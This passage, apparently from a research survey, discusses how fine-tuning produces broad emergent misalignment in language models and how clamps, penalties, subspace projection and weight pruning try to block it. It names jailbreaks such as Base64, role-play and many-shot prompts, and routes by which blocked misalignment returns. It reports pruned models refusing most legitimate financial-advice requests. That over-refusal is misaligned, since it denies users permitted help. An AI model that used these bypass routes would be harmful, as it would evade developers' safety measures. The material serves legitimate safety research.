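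The unexplained part plausibly affects behaviour, because it is not just noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear transformation of the original activation can predict a large fraction of an SAE's error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with Gemma Scope, the general-purpose family used in the probe and biology tests. Gemma Scope's errors contained more of this linear structure, some of which could in principle have been learned as features. A better SAE might therefore expose some of what current ones miss, but how much is hard to say, because published figures for "dark matter" measure several different quantities, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

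Cui and colleagues conclude that the unexplained part still holds enough information for the suppressed behaviour, but their replay supports a weaker claim. The clamp keeps the original unexplained part, and the model refused with that part in place. The refusals ended because of an addition that the search had optimised and that the SAE happened not to register.

Some of this result may come from how SAEs respond to small changes in general. An inactive feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, so even a random δ might fall mostly into the unexplained part. A comparison with random changes of the same length, split in the same way, would show how much of the result is specific to recovery.

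### Whether the search finds a route or creates one

In the two-unit example, suppose a clamp holds A at zero, B contributes 0.6, and the output is harmful when the score exceeds 1. A search could restore the harmful output by strengthening the signal that normally drives B until B contributes 1.1, which would reveal a route that the clamp missed. It could also leave B alone and add 0.5 directly to the score. The recovery rate would be the same in both cases, but the second would not reveal a missed route, because the search itself would have added the 0.5 needed to make the output harmful.

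In both cases δ comes from an optimiser with full access to the model, whereas a route has to start from an input. A successful search shows that some state near the clamped one leads to the behaviour, but not that the model would reach that state unaided.

Researchers were concerned before this test that a search could create the effect it appears to find. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined searches for a single direction that represents a concept, in which researchers patch an activation only along that direction. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts but has no effect on later parts of the network. The second can change the output but is zero on both prompts. If the prompts' activations are (2, 0) and (0, 0), copying the whole activation from the first prompt into the second gives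 (2, 0), and the output stays the same. Copying only the component along the diagonal gives (1, 1). The second coordinate is now 1 instead of zero, so the output can change.

Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway. They found an example in the name task, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the model's normal answer. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a related error in which the search joins two unrelated directions that the model ordinarily uses. For example, it might join a direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" to one that determines whether the model uses "is" or "are", so that the model's verbs appear to depend on gender. They found such spurious links in trained models. They also cite a reply to Makelov and colleagues by Wu and colleagues, who argue that an intervention is not flawed merely because it uses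 directions that later layers ignore.

The recovery search is less constrained than these methods because it can use any direction that changes the output, without having to copy anything from another prompt.

The result also depends on what the search is rewarded for. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared learned directions with copying a model's whole state at the same place. In a sentiment task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did. Since the whole state contains that direction, the excess cannot be part of the network's own effect. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the direction to match the network's own effect instead of maximising its size. The biology and name searches also rewarded larger effects, so how easily they recovered the behaviour is a poor measure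 of how much of it the clamp had left intact.

An unrestricted search for a vector can make a model produce text it has never seen. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, optimised one input vector per text while leaving the model's weights unchanged. With the right vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, and up to 1,568 tokens of stories published after the model's release. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) had earlier used a similar search in GPT-2, with one vector for each target sentence. In such cases the vector contains the information, and the model only decodes it.

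### From an edited state to an ordinary prompt

Even a route that is not an artefact of the search might be impossible to trigger through prompts alone. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely puts a model in a state that no prompt produces. Possible prompts are countable, while activations can vary continuously, so the probability that a steered activation exactly matches one produced by a prompt is zero. The proof covers random and difference-in-means steering vectors but not changes optimised for each prompt, though there is little reason to expect those to match a prompt's activation either.

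The theorem rules out only exact matches, so a prompt could still lead to the behaviour without reproducing the steered state. Two different prompts almost surely never give the same activation, yet they often get the same answer. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt could come to the steered state. In their experiments on three small models, prompts that got past refusal moved the activations further from the steered ones, which suggests that prompting and steering end refusal in different ways inside the model.

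For a more direct comparison, Cui and colleagues also tried optimising extra vectors attached to the input. This is closer to what a prompt does, though the vectors need not correspond to any words. It ended refusals too, but it moved the clamped refusal features much further. Changes that enter through the input may therefore work partly by weakening the block instead of going around it. The researchers present their method as a diagnostic, not an attack, which seems right because anyone able to edit activations could usually just remove the clamp.

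### Controls that would separate the two

The limit on δ restricts what the search can find, but the recovery does not need an arbitrarily large change. Kuratov and colleagues set no such limit. On the second set of harmful requests, δ was on average 4.9% as long as the stream it was added to. In a small check on six biology flips, the search recovered none with a limit of 2, four with a limit of 5 and all six with a limit of 10, without any drift in the clamped features.

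But a limit that keeps δ from encoding a long text may still let it encode one letter. Choosing among four answers takes only two bits, and the search was given the correct answer. In the refusal test, the search was steered towards the unclamped model's answer. The unclamped model has the knowledge to answer these questions, but it is unclear whether δ lets the clamped model use that knowledge or supplies the answer itself.

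One way to check whether a suppressed feature can be recovered is to include inputs that lack it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a tiny network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B, which shared an axis with another feature, A, but pointed the opposite way. They then tried two repairs, and both raised the output for B. After they restored a single saved number, the output was higher when B was present than when it was absent in 81.5% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. When they instead took the absolute value of the suppressed score, the figure was 15.9%, because the output rose even more when only A was present. Someone who tested only inputs containing B could have counted both repairs as recoveries.

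Valid flips have the same gap, since they include only examples where the model originally showed the behaviour. The biology test could fill it with little extra work by running the same search towards each of the three wrong answers. If reaching a wrong answer took no larger a change than reaching the right one, the 90 recoveries would be weak evidence that the knowledge survived. If the right answer took a much smaller change, δ would probably be drawing on something the model already had. Running the search on invented facts that no model could have learned would serve the same purpose.

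In related research on matching networks to algorithms, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that a flexible enough search found a near-perfect match even in models that could not do the task. It suggests checking whether what the search learned also works on new data. For the biology questions, researchers could search for one δ that restores many answers, then test it on questions the search had not used. That δ could not contain the answers to the new questions, so if the model got them right, the knowledge must still have been available to it despite the clamp.

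A simpler explanation is that any push might undo the clamp's effect, and random changes of the same size would test this. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) includes such a comparison. On a recipe prompt, suppressing a set of SAE features together replaced the text with placeholders in 4 of 12 outputs, compared with 2 of 400 for matched pushes in random directions.

These controls also affect how to interpret a failed test. If a small δ can also make a model give answers it never knew, almost any set of features narrow enough to be useful will fail the strict test for a bottleneck, whether or not the model has another route. A failure would then be better evidence of what the search can write into the stream than of how well the block works.

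## Further training that restores a blocked behaviour

Unlike a search for a way around a clamp, further training changes a model's weights. It can restore a blocked behaviour by undoing the block or by strengthening a route that the block does not cover. Either could have happened when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on harmful examples, because nothing prevented the fine-tuning from reversing the changes that had made the model refuse. To tell the two apart, researchers need a block that stays in place during training, and they have built such blocks for emergent misalignment.

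### How narrow training causes broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

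Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it is more than a loss of refusal.

To find an internal cause, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They picked out the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most after the bad training, then steered the model with each one. For ten of these features, turning the feature up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better. The most powerful of the ten, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to morally bad characters. It was active in every misaligned model they examined.

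*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also found that fine-tuning on good or bad examples shifted only 7% to 27% of SAE features, and that a small fraction of those accounted for most of the shift. After training on bad examples, features for manipulation and mockery rose, while features for refusal and empathetic language fell.

These experiments establish that changing a few features can affect misalignment, but not that all misalignment depends on them. Some of Wang and colleagues' reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in the reasoning they wrote before answering. Training could target such mentions, but penalising a model's visible reasoning can hide misbehaviour without ending it.

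Training can also reverse the misalignment. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, 200 good examples fully suppressed it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast repair at first, but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, its models repeatedly became misaligned and realigned. These cycles do not show that the old route survived each repair, because the same bad examples would also misalign a fresh model. Faster relearning in each cycle would be better evidence that it survived. *An Emergent Mirage* also found little sign of a stable internal signature of misalignment, so it is not settled whether a few features control it.

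### How BLOCK-EM chooses and penalises features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested whether a model could learn a narrow bad behaviour without the broad one if training could not strengthen the features responsible. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and an SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 20. They chose the features in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned. They then ran the copy and the original on 44 general prompts, and kept the 250 features whose average activation had risen most and the 250 whose activation had fallen most.
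2. They steered with each feature at a fixed strength. Pushing the original model in the feature's misaligned direction tested whether the feature could induce misalignment, and pushing the misaligned copy the other way tested whether it could repair it. They kept at most 80 features.
3. For each of these, they found the greatest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They ranked the features by their effect at that strength and kept the best 20.

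They then went back to the original model and fine-tuned it on the bad financial advice again, this time with a penalty:

L_block = average over answer tokens of [ Σ ReLU(z − z_base)² + Σ ReLU(z_base − z)² ]

Here z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, and z_base is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model that reads the same text. The first sum covers features that rise with misalignment, and the second covers those that fall. Training minimises

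L_total = L_SFT + λ·L_block

where L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a feature that rises with misalignment has an activation of 2 in the original model. If training raises it to 5, the penalty is 3² = 9. If training lowers it to 1, there is no penalty, because the penalty applies only to movement in the misaligned direction. The penalty has no direct effect once training ends, whereas an SAE clamp acts at run time. It also removes no weights, unlike pruning before fine-tuning.

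### Results after one pass through the data

Ustaomeroglu and Qu counted training as successful if the model still learned to give bad financial advice but did not become misaligned on anything else. They measured broad misalignment on 29 prompts that they had not used to choose the features, and used two other language models to judge the responses.

The original model gave no misaligned answers. After one epoch (a single pass through the training data) without the penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned. A penalty of λ = 1,000 reduced that share to 21% with almost no incoherent answers. The strongest penalty, λ = 100,000, reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

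Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the 20 features using only the financial data, but the same set also worked for bad training on six different subjects. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. A set of 42 features reduced misalignment by at least 95%, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for its side effects.

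Using steering tests to choose the features made the penalty more effective. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 features with the largest shifts, without checking their causal effect, reduced it only partly. When the researchers added features to the penalty one after another, misalignment dropped sharply at about 13. The three features that took the set from 10 to 13 had little effect when penalised alone, so the drop seems to depend on penalising enough features at once, as we would expect if several features can partly replace one another.

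### The return of misalignment

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs with the penalty still applied, misalignment gradually returned, even at high values of λ. With λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so training had not simply outweighed it.

The paper considers three explanations, which can all be true at once. In the earlier two-unit example, suppose the penalty keeps A from rising.

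1. The features have changed meaning. The SAE still reports a low value for A, but the model now encodes what A stood for in some other way.
2. The penalty does not cover every relevant direction at layer 20. Training leaves A alone and strengthens B, which is in the same layer.
3. Later layers bypass the block. Layer 20 stays harmless, and layers 21 to 32 learn to produce misaligned answers from it.

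The evidence is strongest against the third explanation. When the researchers froze layers 21 to 32, so that only the layers up to the block could change, misalignment still returned. It can therefore return without changes to the later layers. Those layers may still contribute when they are not frozen, since freezing them in the one-epoch experiments prevented the rise in incoherent answers under strong penalties.

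Activation patching supports the same conclusion. In the model whose misalignment had returned, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the layer-20 activation at each generated token with the original model's activation on the same text. Misaligned answers fell from about 32% to zero, no answers were incoherent, and 2% were refusals. In a weaker test, they replaced only the activations at the prompt's tokens, one layer at a time. This reduced misalignment most at layers before the block.

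The first patching result shows that the later layers need an altered signal from layer 20, but not which part of that signal matters. Any information passing from earlier to later layers must go through the residual stream, and the patch replaced the whole stream at every new token. Patching and freezing also cannot distinguish the first two explanations, because both place the harmful signal at or before layer 20.

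Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that the SAE reconstructed the layer-20 activations well throughout the longer training, which they offer as evidence that the features did not change meaning. They treat this as a quick check, and it is limited because later layers could respond differently to a feature even if the SAE's features can still describe the activations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also cite research in which SAE features usually kept their function when a base model became a chat model.

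Some evidence suggests that misalignment may have returned through directions at the same layer that the block did not cover. When the researchers repeated the three-stage selection on the model in which misalignment had returned, they found new features at layer 20 that could induce and repair misalignment. The new features had weaker effects. Their average score, which adds the misalignment a feature induces to the misalignment it repairs, was 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set.

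Second, they restarted training with a penalty on both old and new features, and misalignment stayed lower at every stage. But the combined set had 100 features, while the original had 20. In the one-epoch experiments, larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, and the source of the features made little difference among sets of the same size. To show that the new features in particular were responsible for misalignment returning, the researchers would have to compare the combined set with 100 features chosen without using the model in which misalignment had returned.

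A fourth possibility is that the 20 features rose on the unrelated questions used to measure misalignment, and misalignment returned by its original route. The penalty applies only to the answers in the training data, which are about finance, so a penalty near zero shows only that the features stayed down on those answers. The repeated selection is some evidence against this possibility, because it would probably have picked the old features again if they had caused the return. Measuring the old features while the model answers the unrelated questions would test this directly.

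Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the blocked behaviour most likely returns through directions the block did not cover. The experiments support this fairly well as a claim about where the signal is, since it has clearly formed by layer 20, but they are less conclusive about whether new features carry it.

### Removing a persona subspace during training

Nadaf tried a different block on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and misalignment did not return. Before any bad training, he looked for directions that represent what kind of person is speaking. The model wrote a neutral answer to a question, then read this answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless, harmful writer and once after one describing a careful, helpful writer. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference between the two sets of activations reflected only the description of the writer.

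Nadaf repeated this for questions about medicine, finance, sport and code, and kept up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. The directions kept at a layer define a persona subspace. During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, he removed the subspace from the activations at every token, which is directional ablation of several directions at once.

With the block, 0.0% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned (2,100 answers from three training runs), compared with 27.7% without it. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. This comparison probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because a random subspace contains much less of the model's activity than the persona subspace does.

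In other experiments, adding the subspace's main direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. But removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned reduced the rate of misaligned answers only from 27.9% to 17.7%. Nadaf could not tell whether this was because misalignment has other routes once it has formed or because removal at run time is weaker than removal during training.

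The effect of a block also depends on where it is applied. In another experiment, Nadaf let the activations vary freely but removed the subspace from the weight updates, so that the trained matrices could not learn to write along it. The misalignment rate was 26.6% with this filter and 26.7% without it. Training evidently produced the same behaviour through other changes to the weights.

### Whether the two results conflict

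| | BLOCK-EM | Persona-subspace projection |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| What the block covers | 20 SAE features at layer 20 | Up to 4 directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 |
| How it acts | Penalises movement one way, on answer tokens | Removes all movement, on every token |
| Misaligned after one epoch, no block | 40% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned after two epochs, with block | About 32% (λ = 3,000) | 0.024% |
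| Narrow bad advice | Mostly kept | Lost |

The misalignment rates come from different questions and judges, so only comparisons within a column are reliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that re-scoring the same answers with another judge or threshold can substantially change the measured rate.

Both studies tested models after two epochs, so length of training does not explain the difference up to that point. But Nadaf's two-epoch figure is based on only 700 answers, and an epoch can change the model by different amounts in the two studies. In BLOCK-EM, misalignment kept returning as training continued, so a longer run with the projection would be a useful test.

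Nadaf's block removes at most 12 directions in total, fewer than the 20 features that BLOCK-EM penalises, but it covers more in other respects. It acts at three layers, on the prompt as well as the answer, and it prevents all movement along its directions, whereas a penalty only discourages movement. Its directions may also be broader, because a general trait such as recklessness could be spread over many SAE features, and a single direction could then capture more of it than several features do.

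The effect on the narrow task may matter most. Models trained with BLOCK-EM still gave bad financial advice, but Nadaf's model stopped. The share of its answers that followed the bad training fell from 90.2% to zero. Nadaf had required this share to fall by no more than five points, and he reports the result as a clear failure. He acknowledges that the block may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, not just misalignment.

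This measure is also flawed because it relies on the same alignment scores as the main result, so anything that improves answers in general also lowers it. Even so, none of Nadaf's interventions greatly reduced misalignment while the narrow behaviour remained.

The results are therefore compatible. BLOCK-EM trains the model to give bad advice while blocking some of the features that make the habit general, but with enough training the habit becomes general anyway. Nadaf's block seems to prevent the model from learning either the bad advice or the general habit, so there is much less harmful behaviour for another route to produce. Neither study shows that, over long training, a block can let a model learn to give bad advice and still stop the habit from becoming general.

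Nadaf switched the projection off before testing the model. The model might have learned to give bad advice through other directions while the subspace was missing, and the original model's cautious persona might have overridden that once the subspace was back. Testing the trained model with the projection still on would show whether it had learned another route.

### A block that made misalignment worse

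Steering a model away from a direction during training can have the opposite effect from removing that direction. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering them away from a misaligned persona direction. The rate of broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering along random directions did not raise it, and the result held in three training runs.

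According to Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt explain this as compensation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model fits the bad advice best when its activation along the persona direction is +1. If steering subtracts 2 during training, the weights can still reach +1 by producing +3. When the steering stops, the activation stays at +3, and the model is more misaligned than it would have been without the block. Projection does not create this incentive, because it sets the activation along the direction to zero whatever the weights produce. This failure would not involve an alternative route, since training strengthens the same direction the researchers were trying to suppress.

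Drake and Eberstadt also found that misalignment depends on the training method. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but only 0.3% were when training updated every weight. Both BLOCK-EM and the projection used LoRA, so it is unclear how either would perform when training can update every weight.

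### Stopping training early

If misalignment appears only after a model has learned its task, a developer may be able to avoid it by stopping training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested this on 12 open models that they trained on insecure code. They saved each model at intervals through about 40 training steps and compared its completions of 240 sentences with those of a version trained on secure code.

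Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Seven runs in total produced misalignment. In five of these, there was a point where the model had learned at least 90% of the task but showed no significant misalignment. In the other two, the last point without significant misalignment came when the model had learned 75% and 87% of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8, and its misalignment rose sharply afterwards.

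A small amount of misalignment could remain even when a test result is not statistically significant. A developer would also have to test for misalignment throughout training to know when to stop.

The gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned may exist only for some kinds of data. In Nadaf's unblocked runs on risky financial advice, 30.0% of answers were already misaligned a quarter of the way through the first epoch, and the rate did not rise after that, so stopping at any later checkpoint would not have helped. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment was harder to separate from the task when they trained on medical data. They attribute this to the medical data being closer in meaning to the misaligned behaviour.

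A developer could combine BLOCK-EM with early stopping. BLOCK-EM suppressed misalignment for one epoch, long enough for the model to learn its task, so the developer could stop training before the misalignment returned. Neither measure restrains others who fine-tune an open model, because they can leave out BLOCK-EM's penalty and train for as long as they like.

A model that looks safe at an early checkpoint may also be easy to push into misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein gave adversarial prompts to models whose training they had stopped early. DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted the prompts about as well as the version trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

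## Whether harmful outputs share a mechanism that can be closed

In BLOCK-EM, misalignment came back even though the 20 penalised features stayed suppressed on the training data. If harmful behaviour can always arise without the part a developer blocks, developers would have to keep blocking new parts indefinitely. The strongest evidence against this possibility comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Setting at most about one weight in 100,000 to zero made the models give far fewer harmful answers, across several kinds of harm and under most of the jailbreaks tested.

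### Finding the weights

The method has four steps:

1. Disable refusal in a copy of the model and collect its answers to 412 harmful requests.
2. Estimate how much these answers depend on each weight.
3. Do the same for 412 ordinary instructions and their answers.
4. Take the weights that rank highest for the harmful answers, spare any that also rank high for the ordinary ones, and set the rest to zero.

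The estimate in step 2 is

I = W · ∂L/∂W

where W is the weight and L is the loss, −log p(answer | request), which is low when the model finds the answer likely. The derivative gives the change in the loss for a small increase in the weight. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the derivative is −2, so the score is −1. Setting the weight to zero lowers it by 0.5, which should raise the loss by about 1 and make the harmful answer less likely. A negative score therefore marks a weight that supports the answer, and only such weights are candidates for removal. For ordinary answers the method ignores the sign and spares any weight with a large effect in either direction.

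Each score is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if one weight were removed, so the scores can't be used to predict the effect of removing thousands of weights together. Measuring that effect requires testing the pruned model.

The final sets contained about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting set was the top 0.004% of weights for harmful answers. By these figures, step 4 excluded at least three quarters of that set. Many of the weights the model needs to write a harmful answer are therefore also important for ordinary text, and the experiment concerns the small part that isn't.

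### Harmful answers after pruning

The main tests used Llama and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Orgad and colleagues attacked them in eight ways and scored the replies with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives 0 to a refusal or a useless reply and 1 to a specific, fully harmful answer. The table shows average scores before and after pruning for five of the attacks.

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
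|---|---|---|---|
| Translation plus a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Optimised string added to the prompt | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Request encoded in Base64 | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| 256 examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

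The dashes mark attacks that already failed on the unpruned model. For instance, Llama cannot decode Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

Pruning almost eliminated harmful answers to the first two attacks, which are very different from each other. It did much less against harmless fine-tuning in the larger Qwen model and against the long list of examples in Llama. With 16 examples in the prompt, pruned Llama scored 0.245 and unpruned Llama 0.218. A prompt cannot change weights, so the examples could not have restored the pruned ones. Llama must have used a route that the pruning had missed or only weakened.

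In the hardest test, the researchers combined two of the remaining attacks by removing the weights behind refusal and supplying the opening of a harmful answer. Llama scored 0.35 after pruning, down from 0.67, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Some of these reductions are large, but pruning was far from closing the mechanism in the Qwen model that scored 0.46.

Some of the reduction may also come from caution that remained after refusal was removed. Under the combined attack, the pruned models often wrote nonsense, but in one reply pruned Llama kept repeating a garbled sentence about not providing the information, and in another it wrote that the topic was not safe or legal. The experiments on Qwen3-4B also showed that a model can still decline to help after losing its stock refusals.

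### What else the pruning changed

Pruning slightly reduced the models' general ability. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in the smaller Qwen model. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused more readily.

The benchmarks understate this last effect. When Orgad and colleagues asked for legitimate financial advice, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models seldom refused, but they began to apologise before answering, in 73.0% of replies from the smaller model and 45.9% from the larger. The researchers had expected some spillover, because models learn to refuse requests about matters such as insider trading, which resemble ordinary questions about investing. Refusing most legitimate requests for financial advice is still a serious drawback in a defence, and the researchers present the method as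 a way to study models, not for deployment.

The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful when the researchers supplied an opening to get past their refusals. The quality of Llama's explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. Its judgement suffered more, since it called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. Writing harmful answers and recognising harm seem to depend on different weights, though the two are less separate than the explanation scores alone suggest.

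### One mechanism for several harms

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different harms rely on the same weights. They used one kind of harmful request to choose which weights to prune, then tested the pruned model on another kind. Beforehand, they removed any request that belonged to both kinds, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Pruning the weights chosen with malware requests alone substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Almost every other pairing gave a similar result. Pruning for malware would not have reduced hate speech if each harm had its own mechanism.

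The sets of weights chosen for different harms also overlapped consistently, but their overlap with a set chosen for trivia questions was close to zero. That near-zero overlap may partly reflect the method, which excludes weights that matter for general tasks, the ones the harm and trivia sets were most likely to share.

The trivia questions also served as a control on the pruning itself. If the method could remove any ability selectively, its success with harmful answers would reveal little about how models produce them. When the researchers tried to remove factual recall, harmful answers deteriorated roughly in proportion, so they found no way to remove factual recall while keeping harmful answers intact. However, factual recall is only one ability, and a very broad one. A narrower ability, such as writing limericks or giving tax advice, would be a fairer comparison.

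Even if all harmful outputs share a mechanism, blocking it may not prevent them. They could all share the same two routes, so blocking one would leave the other open.

### Signs of redundancy across layers

Orgad and colleagues also looked for a small group of neighbouring layers where pruning the chosen weights would have as much effect as pruning them throughout the network. They found such a group for refusal in every model, five to seven layers long (11% to 16% of the network), but found none for harmful answers. The table gives the scores under the combined attack when they pruned the chosen weights in only one half of the network.

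| Where the weights were removed | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the layers | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Second half of the layers | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| All layers | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

In Llama, the first half of the weights accounts for nearly all of the effect. In the smaller Qwen model, removing either half alone left the model about as harmful as an unpruned model, which scored 0.64 under the same attack on another set of requests, but removing both halves lowered the score to 0.13. This resembles the two-unit example, where the output survives the loss of A or of B but not of both. On the definition used here, Qwen therefore seems to have at least two routes to harmful outputs, though they may share most of their parts.

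However, when the researchers kept the top-ranked weights and removed the next group in the ranking, harmful answers also declined, though by less. If the two groups belonged to independent routes, each sufficient alone, removing the second group should have changed little. The two groups seem more likely to work together in a single route.

Both results can be true of the same network, because weights can be redundant across layers and still depend on each other within a layer. The Qwen result means that the weights act as a bottleneck only if a developer removes the whole set.

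Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights are necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient. They are clearly not sufficient, since removing all the other weights destroys the model. They are necessary for most of the harmful answers the tests produced, but "necessary" is slightly too strong for the behaviour as a whole, because pruned Llama still answered harmful requests after a long enough prompt.

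### Why alignment training makes the weights easier to separate

The shared mechanism is much harder to remove from a model that has had no safety training. With a loss of at most 0.05 in trivia accuracy, pruning could cut harmful answers by 92% in the instruction-trained Llama but only 48% in its base version. This suggests that the mechanism is not simply a product of training on internet text, since it should then be just as easy to remove from the base model.

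Released checkpoints from each stage of training OLMo 3, an open model, show when the change happens. The table gives the largest reduction in harmful answers that pruning achieved while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 0.10. In the second column the attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer, and in the third the researchers have also removed refusal.

| Stage of training | Opening supplied | Refusal also removed |
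|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47% | – |
| Mid-training | 55% | – |
| Extension to long texts | 78% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, pruning reduces harmful outputs mostly by strengthening refusal, which rose from 46% to 96% of replies. That reduction largely disappears when refusal is removed. After direct preference optimization (DPO), most of the reduction remains without refusal, so pruning has damaged something other than refusal. Orgad and colleagues propose that safety training first adds a refusal mechanism, then compresses what harmful answers depend on into fewer, more separate weights.

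One plausible reason is that DPO lowers the probability of harmful answers while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour elsewhere. This favours processing harmful answers differently from other answers, which plain text prediction does not. The explanation is compatible with the earlier finding that DPO hardly changes any individual weight, because many tiny changes could still alter which weights an answer relies on most.

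The OLMo sequence cannot establish that DPO is the cause, because each checkpoint has also had more training overall than the one before. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, provides a little more evidence. With refusal removed, pruning reduced its harmful answers by only 40% for the same loss of accuracy. The results also varied with model size. The researchers could not separate harmful answers from general ability in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, could do so with some loss of that ability at 7 billion, and did best at 14 and 32 billion.

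Models can still write harmful text after safety training, as the experiments with supplied openings showed, but the training may make that ability easier to remove afterwards. This complicates the usual account of safety training as a thin layer over an unchanged model.

### Pruning before emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment. They used 6,000 examples each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each subject, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples, recorded its answers to the other 1,000 prompts, and used those answers to score the weights. They pruned the chosen weights from the original model, then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

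Pruning substantially reduced misalignment outside the training subject for all three subjects, and pruning weights chosen using one subject usually reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. The pruned models still learned the narrow bad advice as well as unpruned ones did, even on the prompts used to choose the weights. This is a better result than Nadaf's, whose block also stopped the model from learning the advice. Pruning had some side effects, including a marked loss of coding ability in the smaller Qwen model when the weights were chosen using sports advice.

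BLOCK-EM failed when tested over more epochs, so this block would need the same test to show whether it lasts longer. Fine-tuning can change the pruned weights again unless something holds them at zero.

The experiment also shows that a single mechanism does not explain all harmful behaviour. Removing the weights behind answers to harmful requests only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, and by much less than removing the weights selected for emergent misalignment itself. A developer who disabled the first mechanism would still have to deal with the one behind emergent misalignment.

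### Whether fine-tuning finds a new route

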